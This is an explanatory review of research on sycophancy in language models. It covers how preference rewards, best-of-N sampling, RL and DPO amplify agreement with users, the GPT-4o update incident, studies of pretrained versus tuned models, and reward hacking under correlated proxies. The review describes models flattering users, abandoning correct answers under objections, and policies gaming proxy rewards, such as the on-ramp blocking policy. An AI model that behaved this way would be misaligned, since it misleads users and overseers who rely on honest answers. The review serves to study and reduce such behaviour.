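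This prediction was unlikely to fail, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the replies. The result is still somewhat informative. The gaps came from replies that other models were instructed to write, yet they predicted the direction of selection among replies that a new model wrote normally. A few extreme scores could also have given the average gap the wrong sign, but evidently this mostly didn't happen. A harder test would select replies with one reward model and sort the prompts by another, or by human labelers' choices.

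This experiment also doesn't establish whether best-of-N makes the model more sycophantic overall. Suppose the gap is positive on 35% of prompts, and the agreeing reply outscores the correction in 70% of mixed pairs on those prompts and 30% on the rest. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, best-of-2 lowers the average rate of agreement by 2.5 percentage points. If it agrees 50% of the time where the gap is positive and 10% of the time elsewhere, best-of-2 raises the average by 1.2 points. The second pattern is plausible if the reward model and the policy err on the same questions.

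Sharma and colleagues had done a similar experiment with the preference model from the training of Claude 2, which learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and measured three kinds of sycophancy as N rose from 1 to 32:

- Answer sycophancy is the effect of a user's tentative suggestion on the accuracy of the answers.
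- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the model repeats a user's mistake. The user names the wrong poet for a famous poem and asks for an analysis.
- Feedback sycophancy is how much the model's comments on an argument depend on whether the user claims to like it.

Answer and mimicry sycophancy fit the narrow definition reasonably well. Feedback sycophancy doesn't, since there is no fact to check the comments against.

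Best-of-N sampling against the Claude 2 preference model reduced both answer and mimicry sycophancy relative to the base policy.

The preference model could have selected less sycophantic responses than it did. Sharma and colleagues put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them, and the same model then consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The network and the candidate responses hadn't changed, so the network evidently already had some information about which responses were more truthful, but its ordinary scores gave that information too little weight.

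"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" measured this with a set of 266 misconceptions. For each one, it sampled 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic and compared several ways of choosing among them, including a hypothetical "oracle" that always prefers a truthful reply. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the Claude 2 preference model and about 25% with the oracle. The oracle chooses a sycophantic reply only when none of the 4,096 is truthful, so for about half of these misconceptions, the preference model gave a sycophantic reply the highest score even though a truthful one was available.

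Across all the misconceptions, selecting with the Claude 2 preference model still reduced sycophancy, and adding the request for truth reduced it somewhat further. The starting model had been instructed to agree, so it had a lot of room to improve. A reward can therefore be far worse than a truthful one without amplifying sycophancy.

### Reinforcement learning

Best-of-N sampling does not change the network, so its effects may differ from those of training. Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy at intervals during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and found that feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose. Mimicry sycophancy fell under best-of-N, although both methods used the same preference model.

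The paper leaves the reason to future work, but there are several possible explanations. The two experiments started from different models, which may account for the difference. Training can also move further from the base policy than best-of-32 sampling, whose KL divergence from it is at most about 2.5 nats. Finally, training changes parameters that all prompts share, so a tendency to agree that was rewarded on other prompts could have spread to questions about poems.

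The mimicry result is probably the best early evidence of amplification in a commercial model, because the user's claim is false and all five chatbots in the study could name the right poet when asked. But the test covers only 15 poems, in 300 prompts. It counts a response as sycophantic if it mentions the wrong poet and not the right one, so a response that names no poet passes. A model that learned to mention the poet the user named more often would score as more sycophantic even if it were no less willing to correct the user. The result also comes from a single training run, with a mixture of prompts that outsiders can't examine.

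More recently, Shapira and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Llama 3 model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for this step). The PPO version was more sycophantic.

This fits the theory, but it has little connection to the reward gaps they measured. Judging by its name, the PPO checkpoint comes from Yin, Yang and colleagues' *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). They trained it against their own reward model, which isn't one of the three with measured gaps. Unusually, this reward model divides a response into short segments, starting a new one wherever the next word is hard to predict, and scores each segment separately. Their *rlhflow-llama-3-sft-segment Model Card* lists the same fine-tuned Llama 3 model as its starting point and a large mixture of public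 preference datasets as its training data. One of these is HH-RLHF, where labelers chose the inappropriately agreeing response somewhat more often than not.

The PPO result is therefore evidence that training against one reward learned from preference data made one model more sycophantic. It doesn't show that a measured gap predicts the effect of training. One could test this by scoring the 128 replies per prompt with Yin and colleagues' reward model and checking whether agreement rose mainly where that model scores it higher.

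Two details of the training further complicate the comparison. Yin and colleagues multiplied the divergence penalty by 0.01, which corresponds to an optimization strength of 100 in the notation used here. Two passes through the training prompts may have stopped well short of the optimum for that value, but this is still far from the weak optimization for which the average gap is a reliable guide. Training also lengthened responses, from an average of 1,221 characters to 2,264 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. Longer answers could explain some of the change in sycophancy, though it isn't obvious whether they would raise or lower it.

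### Rewards from AI judges

The mechanism doesn't require human labelers. The formulas for amplification start from a reward, and they apply whether that reward came from crowdworkers or from another language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on scores from an AI judge.

The judge followed a written rubric, a list of criteria built around a single value. The researchers started with 3,602 values cataloged from real chatbot conversations and picked 20 that seemed most likely to make a judge favor sycophantic responses, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness penalizes responses that "challenge the user's position". The one for social harmony rewards responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the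 user is factually wrong".

Each value had two rubrics, one that emphasized it and one that suppressed it by putting its opposite first, for a total of 40 training runs. The runs used GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, the judge scores them, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group, so even a small, consistent bonus for agreement can have a strong effect if little else distinguishes the responses.

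The team tested each trained model on about 3,300 messages written to elicit agreement from a chatbot. A separate grader, prompted differently from the training judge, counted how often the model agreed inappropriately. This measure is broader than sycophancy as defined here, because some of the claims in the messages are contested or unverifiable. The grader seems fairly reliable, as it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

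The difference between emphasized and suppressed rubrics grew throughout training:

| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) | Gap on the 0–6 agreeableness scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 250 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 1.66 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 | 0.17 |

After the first few steps, the gap in inappropriate agreement grew by roughly 2.5 to 3 points per thousand steps, with no sign of leveling off. This is about what one would expect from weak optimization, where the change is proportional to the optimization strength. Longer training might have widened the gap, but nobody has tested this.

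At step 1,000, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with emphasized rubrics and 36.9% with suppressed ones. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so about two-thirds of the 3-point gap came from the emphasized rubrics raising agreement and the rest from the suppressed rubrics lowering it. Supportiveness had the largest gap of any value, at 6 points.

Individual gaps are uncertain because each rubric had only one training run and, with about 3,300 messages, sampling error alone gives each rate a margin of about ±1.7 points. The overall pattern is much more certain, because the emphasized rubric led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the chance of this would be about one in a million.

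Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these values to make the effect easy to see, and they warn against using the result to estimate how common or large the effect is in deployed systems. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were positive and others negative. Rewarding a value doesn't generally make a model more agreeable, and the outcome depends on what the rubric counts as an example of that value.

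Three points is also a small effect, given that several of the rubrics openly reward deference. One possible reason is that the model's behavior on many of the messages was already nearly fixed. An average rate of 38% could mean that the model agrees 38% of the time on every message, or that it always agrees on 38% of them and never on the others. In the second case, optimization would have very little to amplify. The experiment sampled only one response per message, so its results can't distinguish these cases.

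The result still qualifies a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight, which could avoid the biases of human labelers. An AI judge does remove the labeler's wish to spare the user's feelings. But someone has to tell the judge what to reward, and a model that turned "supportiveness" into criteria included a preference for agreement without being asked to. The judge is usually also a language model that has gone through preference training, so it may have picked up some of the labelers' tastes. One practical advantage of a written rubric over human taste is that developers can read it before training and delete the line about avoiding corrections.

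### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too sycophantic. The company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its longer account of the incident, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

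If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, the total reward gap is the same weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreeing responses, and two changes each shift the total by 0.3 toward agreement. With either change alone, corrections still score 0.2 higher and training continues to reduce sycophancy, but with both, agreement scores 0.1 higher and training increases it. This matches OpenAI's description of changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model more sycophantic in combination. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before merging them, and separate tests would miss such an effect.

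Thumbs-up data also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect such ratings to produce more sycophantic rewards. The incident fits their conjecture but doesn't test it, because there was no comparison with ratings by other people.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model. But the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between responses and patterns of use. If users reward agreement, a more sycophantic model will do well on all of these, for the same reason that it does well on the reward. None of the checks before deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the positive results, a decision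 it later called wrong.

Most of the changes OpenAI announced afterward concern testing. It added sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and committed to treating behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. On the reward itself, the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help if people come to regret being flattered, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of what users like.

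The incident is suggestive evidence of amplification at best. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up signal. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without further training. Much of the behavior in the incident also falls outside the narrow definition of sycophancy.

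OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with the standard GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

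These numbers are consistent with the theory, since a reward that penalizes sycophancy should reduce it. But we can't isolate the effect of the new signal from them, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. If the tests used a grader similar to the one in training, part of the improvement could also come from the model learning what that grader scores highly. Testing on real traffic makes the conversations more realistic but wouldn't rule this out.

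## Agreement that arises without being preferred in the data

Training on preference pairs can make a model more sycophantic even if the agreeing response is usually the rejected one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found this in OLMo 3, a family of language models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public, and reported it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Neither of the routes described so far easily explains the result, because it didn't come from labelers preferring agreement, and responses that agreed with false claims were mostly rejected.

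### Giving in to a bare challenge

Blank and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after each stage of its post-training. The model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then objected without suggesting another answer, for example with "That's wrong! Try again." They used 11 such objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The objection was therefore always mistaken, and a model that dropped its answer was sycophantic in the narrow sense.

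After fine-tuning on example answers, the model gave in 12% of the time when the user objected without naming an alternative. This rose to 32% after DPO and was 33% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The increase was specific to this kind of objection. When the user proposed a particular wrong answer, the fine-tuned model already switched 97.5% of the time, so DPO could barely raise the rate.

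The DPO data contain about 260,000 pairs, and almost none resemble this test. Only 4% are conversations of more than one turn. A keyword search followed by an automated check found 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. In all 11, the chosen and rejected responses both do what the user asks, and the chosen one does it better.

To look for a subtler preference, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 score how strongly each response endorsed the user's stance, from 0 to 1. Chosen responses scored 0.010 lower than rejected ones on average. That number is less informative than it looks, because 87% of the pairs involve no stance and both of their responses automatically score 0.5. Among the remaining pairs, chosen responses scored 0.081 lower. The mixed pairs give the clearest picture:

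| User's premise | Mixed pairs | Agreeing response was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

These labels reward correctness about as reliably as the careful labelers did in the earlier worked example, but training on them almost tripled the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers.

### Learning the difference between two models

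Blank and colleagues propose an explanation based on which models wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. Nobody compared the two, because this method, known as delta learning, assumes that the large model's answer is usually better. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 models.

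With delta learning, predicting the label means guessing which model wrote which response. Let C(y) be the probability that the large model gives response y to a prompt, and R(y) the probability that the small one does. For a pair of responses a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are

[C(a) · R(b)] / [C(b) · R(a)],

because either the large model wrote a and the small one wrote b, or the reverse. The logarithm of these odds is a difference between two scores, each of the form

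r(y) = log C(y) − log R(y).

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward that best explains the labels is the log ratio between the two writers' probabilities. Setting this equal to DPO's implicit reward, the scaled log ratio between the trained policy and the base policy, gives the policy that DPO aims for:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · [C(y) / R(y)]^β.

The student moves toward whatever the large model does more often than the small one, however rarely either of them does it.

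Giving in to a bare challenge is rare in both writers. Qwen3-32B does it 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time. The log ratio is ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1, for giving in and ln(86.4/99.4), or about −0.1, for holding firm. The reward gap is therefore about 3.3 in favor of giving in, even though the large model holds firm six times out of seven. If the formula applied to these prompts at β = 0.5, a student that started at 12.5% would end at 42%. With the labels reversed it would end below 3%. (The actual training used a normalized variant of DPO, whose β isn't comparable, so this is an illustration and not a prediction.)

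Blank and colleagues trained one student on the delta-learning pairs and another with the labels reversed, so that the small model's responses counted as better. The first student gave in 35% of the time (38% in their full results), far more often than either of the models that wrote its data. The reversed student gave in 0.6% of the time, but it was also a much worse model. Its accuracy on the full question set fell to 39%, from 56% before DPO, partly because it started to write long answers that the test cut off. The reversal therefore changed a lot besides sycophancy, but the difference between the two rates is large enough that the labels clearly matter.

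### Fifteen pairs of teachers

Results from a single pair of writer models can't show that the student's sycophancy comes from theirs. Blank and colleagues therefore trained 15 students on the same prompts, using different pairs of writer models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They measured how often each writer gave in to the user and compared the log of the ratio between the two writers' rates with the student's rate. The log ratio accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' rates. A student's rate rises by roughly 4 to 5 percentage points each time the ratio doubles.

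Much of that correlation comes from one model. Qwen3-0.6B almost never gives in, so every pair that includes it has an extreme ratio. Without those pairs, R² is only about 0.2 when recalculated from the published rates.

Model size is another plausible explanation, since the larger model in a pair is usually both more capable and more likely to give in. In two families the larger model is not more likely to give in, but their results conflict. In OLMo 2, the 7-billion-parameter model gives in more often than the 32-billion one (46% against 27%). The student's rate was 18% when the smaller model wrote the chosen responses and 12% when the larger one did, as the sycophancy explanation predicts. In Qwen3, the 4-billion and 14-billion models give in about equally often (6.7% and 5.3%), so the same explanation predicts little change in the student. Its rate rose to 24.5% when the larger model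 wrote the chosen responses and fell to 6.6% when the smaller one did.

Some other difference between strong and weak models must therefore contribute, possibly readiness to follow instructions. Several of the 11 objections are orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", and a student that has learned to follow orders better might obey these too. Blank and colleagues didn't test this.

The source of the pairs makes a large difference. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged raised the rate to 21%, less than half the increase from the full data. Tülu 3, another open model, used judged pairs throughout, and its rate fell during DPO from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced its pairs with responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B to the same prompts, the rate rose to 27%. So DPO doesn't by itself make a model sycophantic, and these prompts didn't either. With judged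 pairs, the winner and the loser can each come from many different models, so the average difference between them is likely to be smaller.

### Other objectives, and a signal that filters miss

Six other methods that train on chosen and rejected responses (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. The results for IPO and one version of APO are hard to interpret because students trained with them often failed to give a readable answer to the objection. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate only to 21%. This fits the formula, since imitation moves the student toward C, which gives in about as often as the student already did, while a contrastive method can move the student well past C, away from R.

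If a small set of unusual pairs caused the effect, removing them should prevent it. Blank and colleagues tried a method that compares the network's internal activations before and after DPO and finds the training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differ in the same direction. Removing the 30,000 pairs it ranked highest had reduced another unwanted behavior by 63%, but removing up to 60,000 had no clear effect here.

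They also ranked the delta-learning pairs by how well they matched a system prompt that tells the model to yield to social pressure. Under OLMo's own training settings, a student trained on the top 25,000 pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on a random 25,000. Under other settings, the difference was less than 3 percentage points. The ranking method can work, since it picked out influential pairs in an older preference dataset.

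Training on random samples shows why filtering is difficult. A student trained on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs gave in 14% of the time, one trained on 50,000 pairs 27%, and one trained on 75,000 pairs 31%, about the same as the full DPO model. Most of the data is therefore redundant for producing this behavior, and deleting 60,000 pairs at random probably wouldn't change the rate either. The failed filters make it unlikely that a few bad examples cause the behavior, though they don't prove that every pair contributes equally.

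### How far this contradicts the reward-gap account

In Shapira and colleagues' account, choices between responses determine whether agreement earns a higher reward, and optimization then amplifies what the reward favors. The OLMo result challenges only the first claim. The second holds by definition for DPO, whose implicit reward is the change in log probability. The odds of giving in tripled, so the implicit reward must favor giving in on these prompts, but how it came to do so still needs explaining.

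The agreement didn't come from a preference for agreeing with false premises. Such agreement had a win rate of 10.6%, or log odds of −2.1, which is strong pressure toward correction. The simplest version of the spurious route also fails, because agreement wins just 34.3% of all the mixed pairs, so a reward model that could detect only agreement would learn to penalize it. A reward model that could also detect correctness would fit the figures for true and false premises with a weight of about 2.0 on correctness and −0.1 on agreement.

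Blank and colleagues didn't test the following analysis. A reward model could still learn a more selective spurious association, because agreement with a true premise wins 87.3% of the time. The network may recognize the kind of message that tends to contain a true premise, even if it can't detect whether a particular premise is true. For example, people who write "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong" are probably right more often than not. The reward model could then favor agreement with such messages while penalizing agreement on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern about human preference data, where a model could learn a broad link between agreement and reward from many valid claims.

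The reward could also favor agreement through extrapolation. Training pairs determine the implicit reward only for the prompts they contain, and the OLMo data contain hardly any objections from users, so the student's response to an objection depends on how the network generalizes. If the internal features that separate Qwen3-32B from Qwen3-0.6B on ordinary requests also make the larger model more likely to give in to objections, learning those features would make the student more likely to give in too. The derivation above holds for objections only if something like this happens.

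Two measurements would help decide between these explanations. Judging by the labels, DPO should make OLMo 3 less likely to endorse a false premise in a first message, and comparing the model before and after DPO on such prompts would show whether it did. One could also train a separate reward model on the same pairs and see whether it scores giving in above holding firm. All the methods in the study train the policy directly, so it is unknown whether a pipeline with a separate reward model would have the same problem.

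The finding is also limited, because a reward model can't learn a difference between writers when a single model writes both responses. Datasets that compare different models, as Chatbot Arena usually does, could carry this kind of signal alongside whatever voters prefer.

### The dispute over pretrained models

Before any preference training, OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 97.5% of the time when the user named one. This part of its sycophancy must therefore come from pretraining or from fine-tuning on examples, and RLHF's amplification starts from there. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which of the two stages is the source.

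The dispute began when Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies in which a user states an opinion, then asked a question about that opinion. They found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. A 2023 rerun on OpenAI's models found little or no sycophancy in the pretrained models, and only some of the later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Small changes to the prompt and to how agreement was counted didn't remove the discrepancy. Meanwhile, another team had found that Google's large pretrained PaLM models were sycophantic and that instruction tuning made them more so.

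Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. Perez and colleagues asked about opinions on which people reasonably differ, and agreeing with the user on those falls outside the narrow definition of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues later ran other tests on the same 52-billion-parameter model and found that feedback and answer sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, while mimicry showed no clear trend. A lack of change on one test therefore doesn't mean that training had no effect on the others.

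Recent studies of factual questions disagree just as sharply. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted misleading cues into multiple-choice questions and counted how often models switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested. Four of the five pretrained models switched only 0.2% to 4% as often as their instruction-tuned versions. The pretrained Llama 3.1 switched 11 times, and the tuned version about 5,950 times. Only Qwen2.5 switched more often in its pretrained version, possibly because its developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining data.

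De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found the opposite pattern. They tested 56 open models on questions with one true and one plausible false answer. On the same questions, pretrained models switched to the false answer 23.3% of the time and instruction-tuned models 16.3%. Instruction tuning made 17 of 23 models more robust. Five of the six that got worse had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

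### How firmly a model holds an answer

Whether a model switches to a suggested answer depends on two quantities, which these rates combine. The model's lead is the log odds it gives its own answer over the suggested one before the suggestion. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a suggestion pushes two models by 2, one with a lead of 1 switches and one with a lead of 5 doesn't, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

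De Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning increased the lead by 1.1 standard deviations, measured against each model's own spread of leads, but had no detectable effect on the push. A tuned model may therefore look less sycophantic only because it is more confident, and that confidence would also make it less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user is right.

Yao and colleagues applied this distinction to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, covering pretrained models, fine-tuned models, models after DPO and final releases. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before each question, and varied who made the claim and how confidently. They also sent objections after the model answered. The results separate two behaviors that the earlier studies had treated as one.

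Every pretrained model already defers to claims in the prompt, and a claim from a professor has more effect than the same claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues tested ten such pairs of sources on four datasets, and the direction of the difference was the same in the pretrained model and its released descendants in 196 of 200 cases. However, much of the effect does not require anyone to endorse an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" has at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

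The tendency to give in during a conversation develops differently. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, and every later checkpoint dropped them more often at every level of confidence. Released models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers. They also dropped between 6% and 52% of their answers, depending on the model, on the fifth of questions where they were most confident.

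This behavior appears as soon as developers fine-tune on example answers. In Tülu 3, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave in most often and DPO reduced the rate, as Blank and colleagues also found. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. The increase from fine-tuning is therefore part of the base policy, not amplification. Preference training can increase or reduce the tendency but doesn't seem to create it.

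Objections that name another answer are even more effective. Released and intermediate models followed a wrong suggestion on 12% to 52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came in reply to their answer. In several model families, the model's confidence in its original answer made almost no difference to how often it followed these replies. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the suggestion as evidence would resist it more when it had been surer of its answer. Qwen2.5's released model did resist more when it had been surer, so the failure isn't an inevitable result of post-training.

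The distinction explains part of the older dispute. Perez and colleagues measured agreement with a view stated in the prompt. Yang and colleagues used three of the same tests and found that preference training changed sycophancy little in three open model families. Blank and colleagues found a large effect of DPO in one family, but they measured responses to bare objections, so the results are compatible.

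The distinction doesn't account for the near-zero rates that Gupta and colleagues report for pretrained models. Yao and colleagues, like De Marez and colleagues, found that pretrained models usually switch more often than tuned ones when a claim comes before the question. Gupta and colleagues pooled seven kinds of cue, most of which aren't opinions of the user, but this can hardly explain why they found a rate hundreds of times lower rather than higher. Chat formatting isn't an obvious cause either, since Yao and colleagues saw the behavior both with and without it. The contradiction remains unexplained. All of these studies also used single-letter answers from fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about models that reason before they answer.

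Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that sycophancy has more than one mechanism. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a network on a prompt containing the user's wrong opinion and replaced parts of its computation with the same parts from a run without the opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carry the opinion to the position where the model answers, several layers before the model retrieves an answer. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly. A bare "Are you sure?" works through different heads, which suppress the original answer.

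The match with Yao and colleagues' two behaviors is only partial. The model uses the same heads for an opinion that names an answer, whether the opinion comes before the question or after the model's reply. So the mechanism seems to depend on whether the user names an answer, while the behavior also depends on when the user speaks.

### Sycophancy as too much weight on the user

If pretrained models already defer to professors and strangers, deference to the user may be one case of a broader behavior. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that factual sycophancy is a failure of a generally useful process, revising answers when the conversation supplies new information. A user's unsupported claim is weak evidence, and the model gives it too much weight.

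One study tested four recent commercial models, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic, on questions the models could answer correctly on their own. Each prompt attributed the same wrong answer to a different source. Experts, reference works and lookup tools influenced the models' answers far more than the user's belief did. When the prompt stated a source's past accuracy, models followed more accurate sources more often. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The user still had some special influence, because an unsupported claim from the user swayed the models more than one from a neutral third party.

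A model that agrees in order to please should behave differently when the user can't see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told the models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both cases. This is evidence against the approval explanation, but both prompts also said that only factual correctness would count toward the score, which could have reduced any tendency to please. More importantly, training that rewards agreement could produce a habit of agreeing whether or not the user will see the answer.

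Comparisons of how often models follow users and how often they follow reliable sources support the proposal better. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestions came from sources described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so a lower rate isn't always better. Differences in confidence between the two models could produce the same pattern, but the two rates also fell together within a single model when the researchers used prompts or other interventions to reduce sycophancy.

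The researchers then looked in two open models for weights involved in both sycophancy and accepting corrections from reliable sources. Setting 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero made it less sycophantic and left its general abilities nearly intact. It also made the model less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, although the researchers had chosen the weights using only examples of sycophancy. When they searched separately using only examples of reliable sources, they found about a third of the same weights. By comparison, repeating the original search with new examples recovered 70% to 85% of them, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete.

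Personal context that contains no claim about the question can also raise agreement. The user profiles mentioned earlier raised it in all 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, though a profile of a different person had little effect.

The updating account and the reward account are compatible, because the first describes what a model does with a user's claim and the second describes how training could change the weight the model gives it. Yao and colleagues' measurements don't show post-training raising the weight of the user's claims in particular, as it should if rewards for agreeing with users were the main influence. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, post-training increased the weight of the user's and the professor's claims together, to between two and four logits above a bare mention of the answer. In the Llama 3.1 family, it left both roughly unchanged. But these measurements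 cover whole post-training recipes on small models. A more direct test would compare the weight of the same claim from the user and from a third party immediately before and after optimization against a reward known to favor agreement.

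## How this relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. In an often-cited case, an agent in a racing game learned to score highly without finishing the course. Sycophancy is usually listed as another example, alongside padded answers and made-up reasoning, but whether amplified sycophancy qualifies depends on which policy it is compared with and what counts as the true reward. A reward that favors agreement can make a policy more accurate overall, and it can also accurately reflect what labelers chose.

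### A proxy that stops working

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explicitly defines both a proxy reward and reward hacking. A proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward over what the base policy does. Optimizing the proxy is reward hacking if the new policy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable. Optimizing the exact opposite of the true reward ends badly, for example, but it isn't reward hacking because there was no good measure to exploit. The second condition excludes results that are merely disappointing. An older definition counted a proxy as safe only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Laidlaw and colleagues reject that definition because almost no proxy used in practice would meet it.

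One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when humans drive. The trained policy raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind the blockade waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so a correlation measured on human driving contains no information about it. The correlation is an average over the base policy's behavior, and it doesn't limit how far the two rewards can diverge on behavior that the base policy rarely produces.

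The same thing happened with a language model, where a large reward model served as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The base policy averaged 16.4 on the large reward model, while a policy trained on the small one without a penalty averaged 9.2.

### A guarantee from the correlation

How much improvement does the correlation guarantee? Write ρ for it, to keep it apart from the reward r. Let T be the rise in average true reward over the base policy and P the rise in average proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

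T ≥ (1/ρ) · [P − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

The term χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the variance, over the base policy's responses, of the ratio of each response's new probability to its base probability. For the exact optimum, these ratios are the exponential weights from the amplification formula.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that varies linearly with the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − ρ². Reweighting responses can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder therefore accounts for at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) of the proxy's rise, and the true reward accounts for the rest.

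Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence. A policy that keeps only the best half of the base policy's responses has a χ² of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.7. If it keeps only the best 1%, the figures are 99 and 4.6. Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.6 and the proxy follows a normal distribution. Keeping the best half raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations, but the subtracted term is also 0.8, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. Keeping the best 1% raises the proxy by 2.7, but the subtracted term is 8. Harder optimization may still help, but a correlation of 0.6 doesn't rule out harm.

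Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that training should penalize √χ² instead of the KL divergence. In their language-model test, the choice made little difference. At the best setting for each, true reward was 16.9 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.8 with the KL penalty, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs.

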